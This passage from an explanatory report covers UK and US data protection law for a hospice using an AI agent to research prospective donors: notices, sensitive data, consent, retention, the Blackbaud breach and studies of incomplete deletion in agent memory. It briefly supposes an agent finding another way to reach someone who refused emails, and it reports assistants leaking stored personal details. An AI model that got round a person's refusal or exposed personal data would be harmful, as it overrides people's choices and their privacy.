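In *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), the Belgian regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, applied the three steps to the spreadsheets. It accepted that letting others check the research was a legitimate purpose. But publishing everything was unnecessary, because the nonprofit could have disguised the account names and given access only to researchers and journalists who asked. The nonprofit also failed the balancing step. People who tweet about a scandal may expect others to comment on their views, but not to be put on a public list with a label such as "Russophile", which could harm them at work. Twitter's terms warned users that their posts were public, but the regulator held that this did not make the posts free to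 reuse.

EU DisinfoLab also argued that fighting disinformation is in the public interest, which is a separate lawful basis. The regulator answered that this basis needs support in legislation, and that a worthy aim in an organisation's statutes is not enough. The hospice would get the same answer if it argued that its new wing serves the public interest.

The regulator fined EU DisinfoLab €2,700 and Vanderbiest €1,200. It kept the amounts low partly because one was a small nonprofit and the other a private individual. The regulator faulted EU DisinfoLab for sending inspectors undated compliance documents, including a legitimate interests assessment, and admitting only later that none had existed at the time. If the hospice writes its assessment after a complaint arrives, it will be in the same position.

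The case is a weaker guide to profiles that a charity keeps to itself, because the regulator applied the three steps to publishing the data. The hospice has no plan to publish anything. The rules on telling people apply whether or not a charity publishes the data.

### What the hospice has to tell Martin

Because the hospice got its data on Martin from other sources, Article 14 requires it to send him a notice. The hospice would have to tell him who it is and how to contact it, what kinds of data it holds on him, and that it found them in a local newspaper and on the public register of companies. It would have to explain that it wants to decide whether to ask him for money and relies on its legitimate interests. It would also have to tell him about the companies, or kinds of company, that receive his data, any transfer abroad, how long it will keep the file, and his rights, including the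 rights to object and to complain to the ICO.

The hospice must send this within a reasonable period, and no later than one month after it obtains the data. If it contacts Martin sooner, it must tell him in that first message. If it plans to pass his data to someone else, it must tell him by the time it does so. The month starts when the agent collects the data, so a manager who leaves the 200 profiles unread for three weeks has about a week left to notify people.

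An organisation need not tell people what they already know, or give notice where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Recital 62 of the GDPR lists the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards as factors to consider. An organisation that relies on the disproportionate effort exception must still protect people's interests, including by making the information public.

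EU DisinfoLab gave several reasons why this duty should not apply to it. The Belgian regulator held that gathering public tweets falls under Article 14, and refused the nonprofit the exception for scientific research because it had not published a privacy policy. Five press interviews about the study did not make up for the missing policy. The regulator accepted a journalistic exemption for the study itself, because warning people in advance could have jeopardised it. It refused the exemption for the spreadsheets because nobody had weighed the public interest against the position of each person listed. The hospice could not use either argument, because fundraising is neither journalism nor science.

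### The Experian case

The main British litigation on public sources and notice concerns Experian, a credit reference agency that also sells marketing data. It held profiles of about 51 million people, each with up to 13 recorded facts and 370 modelled predictions (*Information Commissioner v Experian Limited*, Upper Tribunal, 2024). In 2020 the ICO ordered Experian to send a notice directly to almost everyone whose data it had obtained from elsewhere, and to stop using the data of anyone it did not notify. Experian appealed to the First-tier Tribunal and largely won in 2023. The Upper Tribunal dismissed the ICO's appeal in 2024.

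Experian won on most of the 51 million people because they had received links to its privacy information, for example through their bank. Few people seem to have followed the links, as visitors from only 130,000 separate internet addresses had reached the relevant part of Experian's website since April 2018. The First-tier Tribunal thought that people who cared could find the information easily enough. According to the Upper Tribunal's *Press Summary* (2024), whether a series of links is enough is "a question of fact and degree".

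Experian lost the part of the case concerning about 5.3 million people whose data came from public sources, mainly the open electoral register, and who had received no notice. It argued that telling them would take disproportionate effort, but the First-tier Tribunal read that exception narrowly. The tribunal said the cost was a business expense that Experian should have met over the years, and that the company was free not to process the data if it found compliance too expensive.

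It is less clear what Experian then had to do. The First-tier Tribunal said it would be disproportionate to make Experian notify those 5.3 million people now, because the cost would fall all at once, the processing had probably harmed nobody, and people might throw away an unexpected letter or be confused or distressed by it. Yet it ordered Experian to notify people whose data came from three public registers, unless Experian first stopped using their data for direct marketing. That order is hard to reconcile with the tribunal's reasons. The Upper Tribunal called the decision "neither well-structured nor particularly well-reasoned", but found no error of law. Either way, Experian has to give notice when it collects such data in future.

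The effort of telling 160 people will not excuse the hospice, since Experian was not excused from telling 5.3 million. The more lenient parts of the decision also fit the hospice badly. The First-tier Tribunal thought the worst likely result of Experian's work was a marketing leaflet, and accepted that Experian's clients wanted mailing lists and did not study individual names. The hospice's manager, however, reads each profile and uses it to decide how much to ask that person for.

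### Telling 160 strangers

At £2 a letter, notifying all 160 strangers would cost £320, about as much as the agent's research on them would. The larger obstacle is embarrassment, because no fundraiser wants the hospice's first letter to someone to say that it has been looking into their finances.

The hospice can soften this by putting the notice in its first invitation, if the invitation goes out within the month. It might tell Martin that it read about his hospital gift, looked up his firm, and would like to show him the plans, with the rest of the notice on the same sheet. A manager can write perhaps 20 good letters like this a month.

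That leaves 140 people. The hospice could send them a plain notice, or delete their profiles before the month is up. The Experian order gives some support for deletion, because it didn't require Experian to notify people whose data it stopped using for marketing before the notice was due. But that was a term of one order, not a ruling by the tribunal on what Article 14 means. Deletion would also have to include the copies in the agent's memory and traces.

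Deletion also leaves people unaware that the hospice profiled them, and the agent could research them again the next month and restart the deadline for telling them. The ICO calls this "invisible processing" and warns that it could prevent people from exercising their rights. A better solution is to have the agent research only as many strangers as the manager can write to. The duty to give notice would then limit the number of profiles, as slow manual research used to.

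A general notice on the hospice's website would not be enough for the strangers it keeps on file, because they have no reason to visit the site. But a notice may be the best the hospice can do for people the agent comes across in passing, such as the other walkers named in the story about Anne. The hospice doesn't want their data and may have no way to reach them, so it has a much stronger argument that telling them individually would take disproportionate effort, especially if it deletes the page quickly.

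### Conditions for sensitive data

Using special category data, such as a record of Anne's depression, requires more than a lawful basis. Article 9 prohibits it unless one of ten further conditions applies. Most of these cover situations such as medical care, employment or legal claims, but a fundraiser might consider three of them.

Explicit consent is one condition for using sensitive data. Anne could give it, but Martin can't consent to research he doesn't know about. The ICO warns that explicit consent may be hard to obtain for agents unless people have a genuine choice, for example if the service also works properly without the sensitive data.

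Another condition covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Anne wrote about her depression on a tribute page, but she may have used a nickname and been writing only for other mourners, so the hospice could not safely assume that she meant it for everyone. The condition does not cover what the agent inferred from her gifts, because Anne has not published those inferences. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that Article 9 also protects data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. In the Belgian case, EU DisinfoLab breached Article 9 even though the users had written the profile texts themselves, because it had not shown that any condition allowed it to publish them.

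Article 9(2)(d) allows a foundation, association or other not-for-profit body with a "political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim" to use sensitive data in its legitimate activities, with appropriate safeguards. For example, a church can keep a list of its congregation, even though the list reveals everyone's religion. The data may relate only to members, former members and people in regular contact with the body in connection with its purposes. The body may not disclose the data outside without the person's consent.

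An ordinary hospice has none of those four aims, so the condition doesn't apply to it. A hospice run by a religious order might qualify, but Martin is neither a member nor in contact with it, and Anne's single gift of £50 is hardly regular contact. For the same reason, a political party can't use the condition to record the supposed views of voters it has never met. An agent could also break the rule on disclosure by typing a name and a religious detail into an outside search engine, even if the person is a member.

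### Permission to make contact

A charity that is allowed to research someone may still not be allowed to email them. In Britain, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) set separate rules for marketing, including fundraising, by phone and electronic message. The table shows how these rules apply if neither Anne nor Martin has objected.

| Route | Anne | Martin |
|---|---|---|
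| Post | Allowed if the hospice passes the three-step test | Allowed on the same terms, with the Article 14 notice in the first letter |
| Live telephone call | Allowed on a number she gave, unless it is on the Telephone Preference Service | Allowed on his firm's published number, unless it is on that register or the one for companies |
| Email, text or social media message | Needs her consent or the charity soft opt-in | Needs his consent, except at a limited company's address |

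Organisations generally need a person's consent to send them electronic messages (Osborne Clarke, 2026). Businesses have long had an exception called the soft opt-in, which lets them email people who gave their details when buying something. Charities could not use it for donors because a donation does not count as a purchase.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave charities their own version of the soft opt-in, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A charity can now send electronic marketing without consent to people who have expressed an interest in its charitable purposes or offered to support them. It must have obtained their contact details in the course of that interest or support, and the messages may serve only its own charitable purposes. It must have offered a simple way to refuse marketing when it collected the details, and must offer one in every message. The ICO's *Charities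 given new flexibility to contact supporters under data law change* (2026) announced final guidance on 28 April, after a consultation that drew more than 140 responses.

The exception does not cover details that charities collected before it took effect, so the hospice can rely on it for Anne only if she gave her email address after that date. If she left the address off the form and the agent found it online, the exception does not apply, because the hospice did not obtain the address through her support.

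Martin has shown an interest in a hospital, but not in the hospice, so the soft opt-in can't apply to him. The exception for company addresses might apply, because the consent rule protects individual subscribers, which include sole traders and some partnerships, but not limited companies. If Martin's firm is a limited company, then under PECR the hospice could email him there without consent. It would still need to pass the three-step test and give him notice. An agent can't tell from an address alone which kind of firm it belongs to.

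The soft opt-in also does not cover research. It allows a charity to send a message without consent, but the charity still needs a lawful basis for using the data behind the message. The Fundraising Regulator, which oversees charity fundraising in most of the UK, told charities to carry out a legitimate interests assessment before deciding to use the soft opt-in.

### The right to object

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the organisation must then stop. It can't weigh the objection against its own needs, as it can with some other uses. The right also covers profiling connected with the marketing, so Martin can object to the research as well as the letters. The hospice must tell him about this right no later than its first communication with him, clearly and separately from other information.

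He needs no form or legal wording. A reply as short as the "Stop." that Guido van Rossum sent to the AI Village's agent would be enough. If he is unhappy with how the hospice handles it, he can complain to the hospice, which has been required to have a process for data protection complaints since 19 June 2026.

An unsubscribe click is a narrower refusal. If Anne uses the link in an email, she has refused further emails but may still be happy to get the Christmas appeal by post. The hospice should record what she refused and, if that is unclear, ask her. An agent that sees only a missing email permission might treat it as a gap and look for another way to reach her. So the hospice has to give the agent a record of the refusal, usually through a suppression list, which means keeping a small amount of data about people who wanted to be left alone.

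## How long records may be kept, and whether an agent can delete them

If Martin objects to the hospice's research, the hospice has to stop using his data for fundraising and delete the profile. Even if he never replies, the storage limitation principle prevents the hospice from keeping the file for longer than its purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't specify a number of months or years, so each organisation has to set its own retention periods, after which it must delete a record or make it anonymous.

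### Why one charity needs several retention periods

The hospice may hold data on Anne for several purposes, which end at different times. If she signed a Gift Aid declaration, the British tax authority, HMRC, requires the hospice to keep the declaration for six years after the last donation on which it claimed tax back. That justifies keeping her name, address and gifts, but not the agent's estimate of her wealth or a note about her mother's illness. A single retention period for the whole database would not work, because six years would be far too long for most of the data and 90 days would leave the hospice unable to support its tax claims.

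| Record | Period the hospice could set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gift and tax records | Six years after the last gift on which it claimed tax | HMRC requires it |
| Live prospects | Until the hospice has paid for the wing, with a review every six months | Fundraisers are still deciding whether and how to approach them |
| Rejected prospects | Until the manager rejects them, and at most four weeks after collection | The purpose has ended, and the month for giving notice is running |
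| Traces | 90 days | Staff need time to investigate mistakes and complaints |
| Suppression list | As long as the hospice raises money | An objection has no expiry date |

Only the six-year figure comes from outside the hospice, so the hospice would have to justify the others itself. A fundraiser who wants to keep records of rejected prospects for longer would need a better reason than the chance that someone who can't give this year could help with the next appeal, because that reason would justify keeping a file on almost everyone.

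How long to keep traces is harder to decide, because the trace is the hospice's best evidence of what its agent collected but also contains the full text of every page the agent opened. One compromise is to delete the page text after 90 days and keep a shorter log without names that records which tools the agent used and when.

The retention schedule of Blackbaud (2024), a large American supplier of donor databases, sets different periods for different kinds of data. Blackbaud generally deletes a customer's data within three months of the end of a contract, and most backups expire within another three. It normally deletes data used for analysis within six months of delivery, but the daily files that hospitals use to screen patients as possible donors are deleted within 10 days. It keeps some benchmarking reports for 24 months. Blackbaud keeps the records in a customer's database for as long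 as the contract lasts, so a charity that is still a customer has to set its own retention periods.

### How the retention period sets the number of people at risk

If an agent creates the same number of profiles every day and the charity deletes each one at a fixed age, the number on file eventually settles at a constant level:

stock = new profiles per day × days kept

If an agent adds 40 profiles a day, a charity that keeps each profile for two years accumulates 29,200 (40 × 730), while one that keeps each for 90 days accumulates only 3,600 (40 × 90). The agent does the same amount of research in both cases, but a thief who copies the database gets about eight times as many profiles from the first charity.

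A charity can keep its useful records without holding a large number of profiles if it sets separate retention periods for the prospects it pursues and those it doesn't. Suppose the manager decides to pursue 4 of each day's 40 prospects and keeps their profiles for two years, but deletes the other 36 after 30 days. The charity then holds 2,920 + 1,080 = 4,000 profiles, close to the 3,600 it would hold if it deleted everything after 90 days. Nearly all of the reduction comes from people the charity has already decided not to approach.

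### The Blackbaud breach

Blackbaud published its schedule after a breach in which thieves took data that the company should already have deleted. According to the legal *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, an attacker got into Blackbaud's systems on 7 February 2020, apparently with a customer's login and password. The attacker then moved from that customer's database into others. Nobody noticed until 20 May, when an engineer spotted a suspicious login on a backup server.

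The stolen files included much of what an agent gathers in prospect research, such as estimated wealth, assets, religious beliefs, and the names and donation histories of people's spouses. Some held bank details, Social Security numbers or the reasons for medical visits. The complaint refers to tens of thousands of affected customers, but the Colorado Attorney General (2023) and other regulators put the number at over 13,000, about a quarter of all customers.

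The attacker was inside for 103 days, and an intruder who stays can also copy new profiles as they arrive. The number of people exposed is therefore the number of profiles added each day multiplied by the sum of the days they are kept and the days the intrusion lasts. At 40 profiles a day, a charity that kept them for two years would expose 33,320 people, and one that kept them for 90 days would expose 7,720. The shorter period still reduces exposure, but by a factor of about four, compared with about eight when only the profiles already stored are counted.

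Blackbaud had retention policies but did not enforce them. For years longer than it needed to, it kept data belonging to former customers, potential customers, and customers who had switched to products the attack did not affect. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* concludes that the company's indefinite retention of backups exposed people whom the breach would otherwise not have affected. These could include donors to a charity that had cancelled its contract years earlier.

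The company then paid the attacker 24 Bitcoin, worth $235,000 at the time, for a promise to delete the files. It has not been able to confirm that the attacker deleted them. In July 2020 it told customers that the attacker had not accessed bank details or Social Security numbers. It knew by the end of that month that this was wrong, but did not correct the statement until October.

The ICO, the British data protection regulator, reprimanded Blackbaud in September 2021 but did not fine it, according to the ICO's 2022 response to a freedom of information request. American regulators collected about $59 million. The SEC (2023), which oversees American financial markets, settled for $3 million over the company's misleading disclosures. The largest payment, $49.5 million, went to 49 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces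 $49.5 Million Multistate Settlement with Blackbaud* (2023). California settled separately for $6.75 million, on terms that allow Blackbaud to store backups containing personal data only "to the minimum extent necessary", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6.75 Million Settlement Against Blackbaud* (2024).

The FTC did not ask for money, but it alleged that keeping the data too long was an unfair practice in its own right, separate from the weak security. No court tested that argument, because Blackbaud settled without admitting or denying it. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company must:

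- delete customer backup files that it does not need to provide its services, within 90 days, unless the customer asks it to keep them;
- publish and follow a retention schedule for backups that gives the purpose, the specific business need and a set time for deletion, with no indefinite retention;
- apply that schedule to the databases of former customers and of those who have moved to another product;
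- keep no personal data that it does not need for the purpose for which it stores it;
- pay for independent security assessments every two years for 20 years.

The FTC (2024) made the order final in May, and Blackbaud's schedule followed in August. Under the order, the company decides how long each retention period lasts but must give a reason for it. A hospice could use the same three headings for its own schedule.

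EPIC, an American privacy group, supported the deletion terms, arguing that hackers cannot steal data that does not exist. Better deletion would have protected people whose charities had left Blackbaud, but it would not have kept the attacker out or protected the donors of current customers, whose records Blackbaud still needed. Under the GDPR, the hospice's contract with a supplier must require the supplier to delete or return the data when the service ends, and the hospice should ask how long the supplier keeps backups after that.

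The order defines deletion as removing data so that nobody keeps it in retrievable form and it "cannot be retrieved in the normal course of business". Staff can usually check this with a conventional database, but it is much harder to check with an agent, because the agent writes new text from what it reads.

### Where an agent leaves copies

Suppose the manager deletes Martin's profile from the donor database. The table shows where else his data may be.

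| Place | What it may hold about Martin | Effect of deleting his profile |
|---|---|---|
| Donor database | The finished profile | Staff can no longer see it, but the text may stay in the file until the software reuses the space |
| Agent's notes | "Anne's brother owns a building firm" | None, and the note may be filed under Anne |
| Summaries | A line in a weekly list of promising prospects | None |
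| Search index | Notes converted into numbers, so that the agent can find text with a similar meaning | None until someone updates the index, and software can recover much of the text from the numbers |
| Trace | The whole newspaper story and every search on his name | None |
| Other agents | A message passing his name to an agent that drafts letters | None |
| Backups | Everything above, as it stood on the day of the backup | None until the backup expires |

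Deleting a record can create another copy of it. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, an open-source program that gives agents a memory, writes the old text into a history table when a user deletes a memory. The history may help developers trace faults, but a charity that relied on the delete command would still hold the data.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and found more work on accumulating and retrieving that information than on discarding it. The review also covers task lists, audit records and information that several agents share, which a charity could overlook if it searched only the part of the system labelled "memory".

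The AI Village shows how copies build up when nobody sets a time limit. Binksmith explains that after every 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to write down everything worth remembering from its current session, and adds this to the end of its existing memory. When the memory gets too long, the agent has to shorten it, but the operators encourage it to keep as much information as it can. The memory lasts indefinitely, even when the operators set a new goal, so an address an agent found for a thank-you email could still be there during a fundraiser months later.

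An agent's memory is shortened when it gets too long, so the age of a record doesn't directly affect whether it survives. An agent sometimes forgets that it has a Twitter account and never posts again, but the same agent might keep a stranger's address for a year. Information that an agent drops from memory also remains elsewhere. The agent can ask about a range of past dates, and another model will read the full chat transcript for that period and answer. The agents also store their projects on GitHub, and Sage has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers.

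To delete all of a person's data, Sage would have to check the memories of more than 15 agents, the transcripts and the agents' projects, and it could not delete copies that researchers had already downloaded. Sage keeps the Village transcripts to study how agents behave over long periods, and the GDPR allows longer storage for research if there are safeguards. A charity that uses an agent to find donors could not rely on that allowance.

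### What an agent can still reveal after a deletion

In late 2026 several research teams tested whether deleting a record removes the information in it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) ran every test in two versions. In one, an agent received an invented secret code, the system summarized the agent's records, and the researchers deleted the record containing the code. The other followed the same steps without giving the agent the code. In both versions, the researchers then asked the agent a direct question. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the deleted code in about two thirds of cases but never gave the code when it had not received it, which rules out guessing.

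The two-thirds figure is a poor guide to how often real systems fail, because the summary joined the original records word for word and so was certain to contain the code. A further experiment is more informative because it left no complete copy of the code anywhere. The researchers stored the code's three parts in separate records, with a public rule for combining them, and three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. Similarly, a search of the hospice agent's memory for Martin's full name might find nothing while separate notes still held his first name, town and firm.

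*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied secrets that remaining records imply but do not state. The researchers planted 456 secrets in simulated conversations that covered one to three months and averaged 2,893 messages. Some messages stated each secret directly, and about eight others revealed it when combined. For example, a contract might name a firm, a company filing might name the firm's owner, and dinner records might name the owner's spouse.

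After each deletion, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question about the secret and measured recovery in two ways. Native recovery is how often the model answers correctly when the system searches its own memory for evidence. Residual recovery is how often the model answers correctly when the researchers give it every surviving item that came from the evidence. The table gives the range of residual recovery across five memory designs and four models.

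| What the system deleted | Residual recovery |
|---|---|
| The disclosure and everything derived from it | 85% to 99% |
| The same, plus the ten messages its search ranked as most relevant | 48% to 86% |
| The same, plus ten messages that a model chose from twenty search results | 39% to 76% |

For each secret, deleting at most five well-chosen messages would have broken every route to it, so ten extra deletions would have been enough. The main obstacle was finding those messages. In a smaller set of tests, searching more widely but still deleting only ten messages worked better than deleting all twenty of the original search results.

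Native recovery was much lower. In one set-up using a GLM model, the system's own search led to the secret in 4.2% of cases, but the surviving evidence was enough for the model to recover it in 54.2%. The search therefore missed about 92% of what the model could have recovered. If the manager asks her agent what it knows about Martin and it finds nothing, she has learned very little about what it still holds.

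Residual recovery is a demanding measure because the researchers designed the evidence to reveal the secret and then gathered it for the model. An ordinary memory may contain fewer clues. But a differently worded question or a better search tool could later retrieve the same items together, and a thief with a copy of the files would not be limited to the agent's own search.

### Deleting everything that came from a record

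A more reliable method is to record which sources the agent used for each note, and delete the notes along with the source. When Saleh and colleagues removed every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt it from the remaining records, the agent no longer gave the code in any tested case. Their benchmark had a complete list of sources for every summary, which a real system may lack.

Deciding what counts as a source is hard, because a model may use something it read without quoting it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives the example of a user who says he lives in Paris. Deleting the two messages that name the city is not enough if a reader can still work it out from later replies. Under the strict rule she proposes, deleting a message also deletes every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, every reply written with those replies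 in its context, and so on.

Ameur and colleagues built a similar rule into encryption. Their system, Linera, encrypts each note with a key calculated from the keys of everything the model could see when it wrote the note. Destroying one source's key makes every note that depends on it unreadable, including copies in old backups, and nobody has to find the notes first.

The researchers tested this against an attacker who steals all the stored files and the current keys after the deletion. The secrets they used appeared in simulated conversations. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the memory in the smaller test, and one with 7 billion wrote it in the larger test.

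| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, smaller test | Secrets recovered, larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 of 35 | 70 of 71 |
| A separate key for each note | 22 of 35 | 67 of 71 |
| Linera | 0 of 35 | 0 of 71 |

Ordinary deletion did badly partly because this attacker could read leftover database space and backups. The model's own copying affected the results for separate keys, because destroying the key to the original message did not affect the notes in which the model had repeated the secret.

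Linera's disadvantage is that it also erases notes that merely had the deleted source in view. If users delete a random share p of the messages, and a note was written from f messages, then

chance that the note survives = (1 − p)^f

When users delete 1% of messages, a note written from four of them has a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 37% for a note written from 100. In measured results, deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the notes when the model wrote from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. Ameur and colleagues could restore the quality of the agent's answers by having the model rewrite the lost notes from the surviving messages. Notes written from four messages also gave better answers to begin with.

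For the hospice, this is a good reason to keep each person's research separate. If 1% of prospects asked for erasure, a summary covering 40 people would have a 33% chance of including at least one of them, in which case the hospice would have to delete or rewrite it. A profile written only from pages about one person would be affected only if that person asked.

### Deletion in commercial assistants

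Most charities will buy an agent whose memory they cannot redesign. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) audited five commercial products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. In June and July 2026, they ran about 3,800 conversations using two invented people with unusual personal details that a model could not know from its training. They then deleted the stored memories and asked about those details.

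Deleting everything greatly reduced how much the products revealed, but all five still revealed some details, including some about health and self-harm. The memory list shown to users also omitted about 20% of the stored details, so a charity can't treat an empty memory page as proof of deletion. In a separate email test, Gemini disclosed stored details to an outside recipient, with a leakage rate of 31.9%.

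Two invented people are a small sample, and the companies may have changed their products since the summer. The audit could observe the products only from outside, so it does not establish where the surviving details were. Ohrimenko's examples suggest they may have remained in the chat history. She removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked it to forget the fact, but Copilot mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, she deleted individual messages, but the information survived in the replies.

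### Which results apply to Martin

These studies tested information that users had supplied about themselves, or made-up secrets. The findings about storage should apply equally to strangers such as Martin, because summaries, search indexes and backups keep text in the same way whoever it describes. There is no reason to expect an agent to delete his records more thoroughly than its own user's.

Martin's request would differ from those in the experiments, where someone knew the secret and asked the system to forget it. He doesn't know what the agent wrote about him and has no access to its memory, so he has to rely on the hospice to find everything. His legal right is also broader than the requests in the experiments, because he can ask the hospice to erase all his personal data. That includes notes that only hint at his wealth, some of which may not name him, such as a note in Anne's file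 that her brother could afford a large gift.

The newspaper story concerns both Martin and Anne, so under the strict rule, erasing it as a source for Martin would also erase anything the agent had learned from it about Anne. The hospice could rewrite Anne's note to leave Martin out, but someone would have to check the new version.

The success rates of the remedies apply less well to Martin's case. The secret codes existed only in the agent's memory, so the agent could no longer produce them once they were completely deleted. Martin's firm is on a public register and the story about the walk is still online, so an agent with web access could find him again within minutes, even if the hospice had deleted every copy of his profile. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that no storage system can remove what a model learned in training, what other sources also contain, or what somebody copied elsewhere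 before the request.

The hospice may also have given his data to others. Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell each recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It can do this only if it kept a list of the companies and agents it sent the data to.

### Why the hospice has to remember Martin

If Martin objects and the hospice deletes all its records of him, its agent can't recognise him next month. It may follow the same story to the same brother and build the profile again. To respect his objection, the hospice has to keep him on its suppression list.

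Whether the hospice can keep using Martin's data depends on the purpose of each use. He can stop it from using his data to raise money, but it can keep his details on a suppression list that it uses only to honour that objection. The ICO has long advised organisations to suppress the details of people who object to marketing instead of just deleting them. The hospice should tell Martin that it will keep an entry and why, because he may otherwise be alarmed to learn that it still has his name after he asked to be forgotten.

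The entry needs enough detail to identify the right man. His name alone would also block his namesake, who has not objected. An email address alone would stop messages but not research. His name, town and firm's registration number should be enough, along with what he refused and when. The entry should leave out his gift to the hospital, his sister and the reason the agent first noticed him.

Hashing can make such a list less revealing. A keyed hash is a scrambled code that a program makes from text using a secret key. The program can check whether new text gives the same code, but nobody can read the original from the code alone. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that stored a keyed hash of the deleted secret and checked anything the agent tried to write to memory. It could block the exact secret from coming back, but it could not remove existing copies. Changing one capital letter or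 space was also enough to get past it.

Hashes therefore work better for email addresses, telephone numbers and company numbers, which a program can standardise before hashing. Names vary too much. A hash of Martin's full name would not match a page that gives only his initial. The hashed entry is still personal data, because the hospice can use its key to check whether a particular person is on the list.

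The agent can check the list without reading it, by sending a name and identifying details to a separate program that returns only yes or no. This keeps the full list of people who asked the hospice to leave them alone out of the agent's context. The check should happen before the agent searches for a person, not just before it writes to them. The agent will still see Martin's name in the story about Anne, but the check can stop it from looking any further.

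It is less clear what to do about rejected prospects who have never objected. Adding them to the list would stop the agent from researching them every month, but the hospice would then be keeping data on people who don't know it has looked at them. It could keep a hashed identifier for each person for a limited time, perhaps until the appeal ends, and argue that notifying them all would take disproportionate effort when the only effect of keeping the identifier is that the hospice leaves them alone.

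Backups need the same check. The ICO accepts that deleted data may remain in a backup until the organisation overwrites it on schedule, as long as nobody uses it in the meantime. If the hospice's database fails and staff restore last month's copy, Martin's profile comes back. Staff have to apply the current suppression list and repeat any other deletions made since the backup before letting the agent read the restored records.

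## Fundraisers' codes of conduct and the gaps in American privacy law

The GDPR imposes most of the British hospice's duties to Martin, from sending him a notice to deleting his profile. An American hospice that gave its agent the same instruction would have very few duties to him. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and most states with general privacy laws of their own exempt nonprofits. Fundraisers' codes of conduct fill part of the gap, but most were written with human researchers and existing donors in mind.

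### State laws that cover charities

About twenty states have a general privacy law. The best known, the California Consumer Privacy Act, applies to organisations run for the "profit or financial benefit" of their owners, so an independent charity is exempt. A charity such as a company's foundation can still be covered if it controls or is controlled by a covered business, shares its branding and receives personal data from it.

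California's privacy law covers many of the companies that sell data to charities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a company's inferences about someone are personal information even if it drew them from public records. Californians can therefore ask a company that compiles its own wealth ratings what it has inferred about them. Since January 2026 they have also been able to send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, which had to start acting on these requests in August. Neither right applies to an independent charity that has already bought someone's rating.

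At least six states have general laws that cover most charities above a certain size.

| State | Charities exempt from the law | Residents whose data a charity must handle in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | No general exemption | 100,000 |
| New Jersey | No general exemption | 100,000 |
| Minnesota | Those set up to fight insurance fraud | 100,000 |
| Oregon | Those set up to fight insurance fraud, and some broadcasting work | 100,000 |
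| Delaware | Those devoted to fighting insurance crime | 35,000 |
| Maryland | Those that only help with insurance fraud cases or disaster response | 35,000 |

Lower thresholds apply to organisations that make money from selling data. A national charity could easily reach the figures in the table. A local hospice probably wouldn't, and its agent's 200 profiles would bring it barely any closer.

Even if a charity is large enough to be covered, these laws would not apply to much of Martin's file, because all six, unlike the GDPR, exclude publicly available information. The definitions vary, but they generally include government records and anything a person has knowingly made public. The company register and Martin's announcement of his hospital gift would both qualify.

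Maryland's law is the strictest of the six on data collection. Since April 2026 it has allowed organisations to collect only data that is reasonably necessary for a product or service the person requested. Martin has requested nothing, so a covered charity would struggle to justify collecting any facts about him that weren't already public.

Washington has no general privacy law, but its My Health My Data Act covers nonprofits of any size, and residents can sue under it. The act also protects health information that an organisation infers from other data. If Anne lived in Washington and an agent inferred from her gifts to mental health charities that she had depression, the hospice would generally need her consent to collect that information.

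Data security laws apply more widely. BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Donor Trust Report 2025* cites an estimate that at least 25 states have such laws, which often require organisations to protect personal information with reasonable safeguards. They affect how a charity stores Martin's profile but don't stop its agent from compiling it.

### Federal rules on charities and patients

The Federal Trade Commission could order Blackbaud to delete old donor records because Blackbaud is a business. The commission has little power over genuine charities, since the FTC Act covers corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members. It can act against a sham charity that enriches its founders, or against a charity's commercial suppliers. If the hospice hires a company to telephone Martin, the company must respect his request to receive no more calls for that charity. The federal telemarketing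 rule doesn't apply to calls from the hospice's own staff. Complaints about the charity itself are more likely to go to a state attorney general.

An American hospice that bills electronically must also follow the federal health privacy rule under HIPAA. The rule lets it use certain patient data for its own fundraising without permission: contact details, age, gender, dates of care, department, treating doctor, outcome and insurance status. The list excludes diagnosis, though a department name such as "oncology" reveals nearly as much. The hospice must mention fundraising in its privacy notice, offer an easy way to opt out in every appeal, and stop sending appeals to anyone who opts out. It also needs a contract with any company that handles the patient data for it, including the supplier of an AI agent.

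The Department of Health and Human Services said in 2013 that hospitals should use patients' outcomes only to exclude those who had died or fared badly from fundraising appeals, but the fundraising rule doesn't state that limit. An AI agent that has outcome data and is looking for reasons people might donate could target families because a relative died.

Since February 2026, a stricter rule has required addiction treatment programmes to give patients a chance to refuse fundraising messages before using their records to raise money. These rules don't protect Martin, because he was never a patient and the agent found him through a newspaper.

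### What five codes require

The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) has been in force since 1 November 2025 and applies to charitable fundraising throughout the UK, even by charities that haven't registered with the regulator. It is not legally binding. The regulator replaced many detailed rules with broad principles, partly so that fundraisers could apply them to new methods without waiting for specific advice.

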